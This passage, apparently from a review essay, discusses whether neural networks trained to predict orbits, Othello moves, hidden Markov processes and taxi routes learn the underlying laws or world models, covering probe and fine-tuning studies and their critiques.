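5. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the predictions are, and compare the result with that of a reference model that receives the true state.

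If the network generalised from the Newtonian state, it and the reference model would treat the same pairs of states as alike. Instead, the network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. To describe its predictions, they ran symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, on five random samples. Here m1 is the planet's mass, m2 the sun's mass and r the distance between them.

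| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | m1 × m2 / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the reference model's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network's predictions, so the searches more likely gave five unrelated formulas because none of them fits that network's function well. If masses are in units of the sun's mass, the second formula is almost constant, because every planet's mass was at most a thousandth of the sun's.

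Another difficulty with the force test is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit. A network can therefore predict orbits well without tracking that mass. This explains at most part of the failure, because results were just as poor for pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion, and for forces scaled so that the planet's mass made no difference.

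Othello networks also did poorly on the inductive-bias probe. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one. It was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63), which suggests that it had learned just enough about the board to find legal moves. Its training was still useful, because after fine-tuning it correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network trained from scratch.

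### Two replies to the orbit study

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argued that fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its internal values. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A formula fitted to the probe's output contained a 1/r² term plus a remainder that is not part of Newton's law.

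Fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and distance, but it can also teach a network something new. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted badly, linear probes detected almost no trace of the gas's internal energy, but a fully fine-tuned network predicted it with a correlation of 0.71. A test that relies on fine-tuning can therefore underestimate or overestimate what a network had already learned.

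The linear probe is better evidence, but it had a typical error of about 25 per cent. Internò and colleagues also did not change the force encoded in the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed, as the Othello researchers did with the board. The network contains information closely related to the force, but it may not use that information to predict orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the original network in *From Kepler to Newton*. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, with no indication of which were close together, and only partly learned their order during training. They trained new transformers on exact coordinates for one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the networks could use. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse.

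| Positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions the network apparently fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and with two it computed a force. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The last term contains the acceleration, which is force divided by mass, and a network given only two positions has to compute that term itself.

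The ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits more accurately, because an error in one position matters less when there are 100. Selecting the most accurate network would therefore have favored Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law. The researchers also supplied part of that law themselves by limiting the force-based network to two positions, which built in the assumption that earlier positions don't matter. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

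### Belief states

For some data, the theory of optimal prediction specifies exactly what a predictor should keep track of. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can calculate a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After a new symbol x, the belief state η becomes

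η' = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where T(x) is a table with the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one.

Suppose a process repeatedly outputs a 0, a 1 and a new random bit, and the observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two symbols are 01, the next must be the random bit. If they are 10, the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next symbol has an even chance of being 0. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 following 01, and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 following 10. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases, even though it makes the same prediction for the next symbol in both.

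Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two such processes. The first has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted. Using linear regression, the researchers found a plane within the network's 64-dimensional internal values where the same fractal appeared. The pattern emerged gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

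The second process emitted two random bits and then their XOR, which gives 36 belief states. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The researchers found this structure only by combining the values from all layers, probably because the last layer needs only the information used to predict the next symbol.

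This is some of the clearest evidence that training on next-symbol prediction can produce the structure that prediction requires. That structure can be much larger than the generator. The first process has three hidden states, but its fractal contains infinitely many belief states. All of them follow from the one-line formula above, so their number does not measure the length of the theory. The regression also does not show whether the network applies that formula or, as in Othello, a collection of local rules that give similar results.

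### When the state and the rule come apart

A network can represent the state correctly and still update it by the wrong rule. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call an internal model faithful if different states of the environment have different internal representations and if predicting the next representation gives the same result as observing what happens and encoding it.

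In one demonstration, the researchers gave a planner the exact state but made its predictions of the next state noisy. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse. The researchers also tested three kinds of trained agent on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. Some agents that learned from camera images earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. One kind of agent had components trained directly on rewards. When the researchers removed these and planned with the internal model alone, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

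By contrast, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that a video model made hanging lamps swing according to a nonlinear equation of motion in cases it had not seen, although its training objective did not include the equation. Yet the model could fail when it had to infer the lamp's state from a single frame.

### Size and content in the same network

None of these experiments on Othello, routes, orbits or belief states measured the description length of a network. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues came closest in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). They point out that ordinary training does not force a transformer to summarise the past, because attention lets it look up earlier symbols. Their method keeps the usual training to predict the next symbol, and also trains the transformer so that a small second network can predict the transformer's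 next internal state from its current state and the new symbol. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the internal state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future.

They trained four networks on the random-walk taxi data and measured the effective rank of each network's internal values, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which those values vary.

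| Training objective | Effective rank | Same-state test | Valid trips, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn | 160 | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns, separately | 58 | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several turns, jointly | 216 | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next turn and next internal state | 53 | 0.71 | 95% |

All four networks chose legal next turns essentially every time. The network with the lowest rank had the most coherent map, and the one with the highest rank had the least coherent. But the second network's rank was about a third of the first's, and it did no better on the same-state test, although it handled detours better. Four networks are too few to establish a relationship. Also, effective rank measures memory, so a network could have compact internal states and still need a long list of rules to update them.

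For smaller tasks, researchers have measured both the size and the content of networks, with mixed results. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that networks performing modular addition differed greatly in compressibility even though they had similar features. In Abudy and colleagues' work on formal languages, however, the network with the shortest description was often the one that implemented the exact law.

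Accurate predictors had mostly learned the law when the training data or the design left no easier way to predict well. Random walks and synthetic games covered situations that shortest routes and championship play rarely reach, and limiting the orbit network to two positions kept it from fitting an ellipse. Even then, the learned theory need not be short, as the Othello network's many local rules suggest. The two kinds of orbit network would allow a direct test of whether description length measures a theory's complexity, because they appear to hold different known theories of the same data. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many bits each takes to describe.
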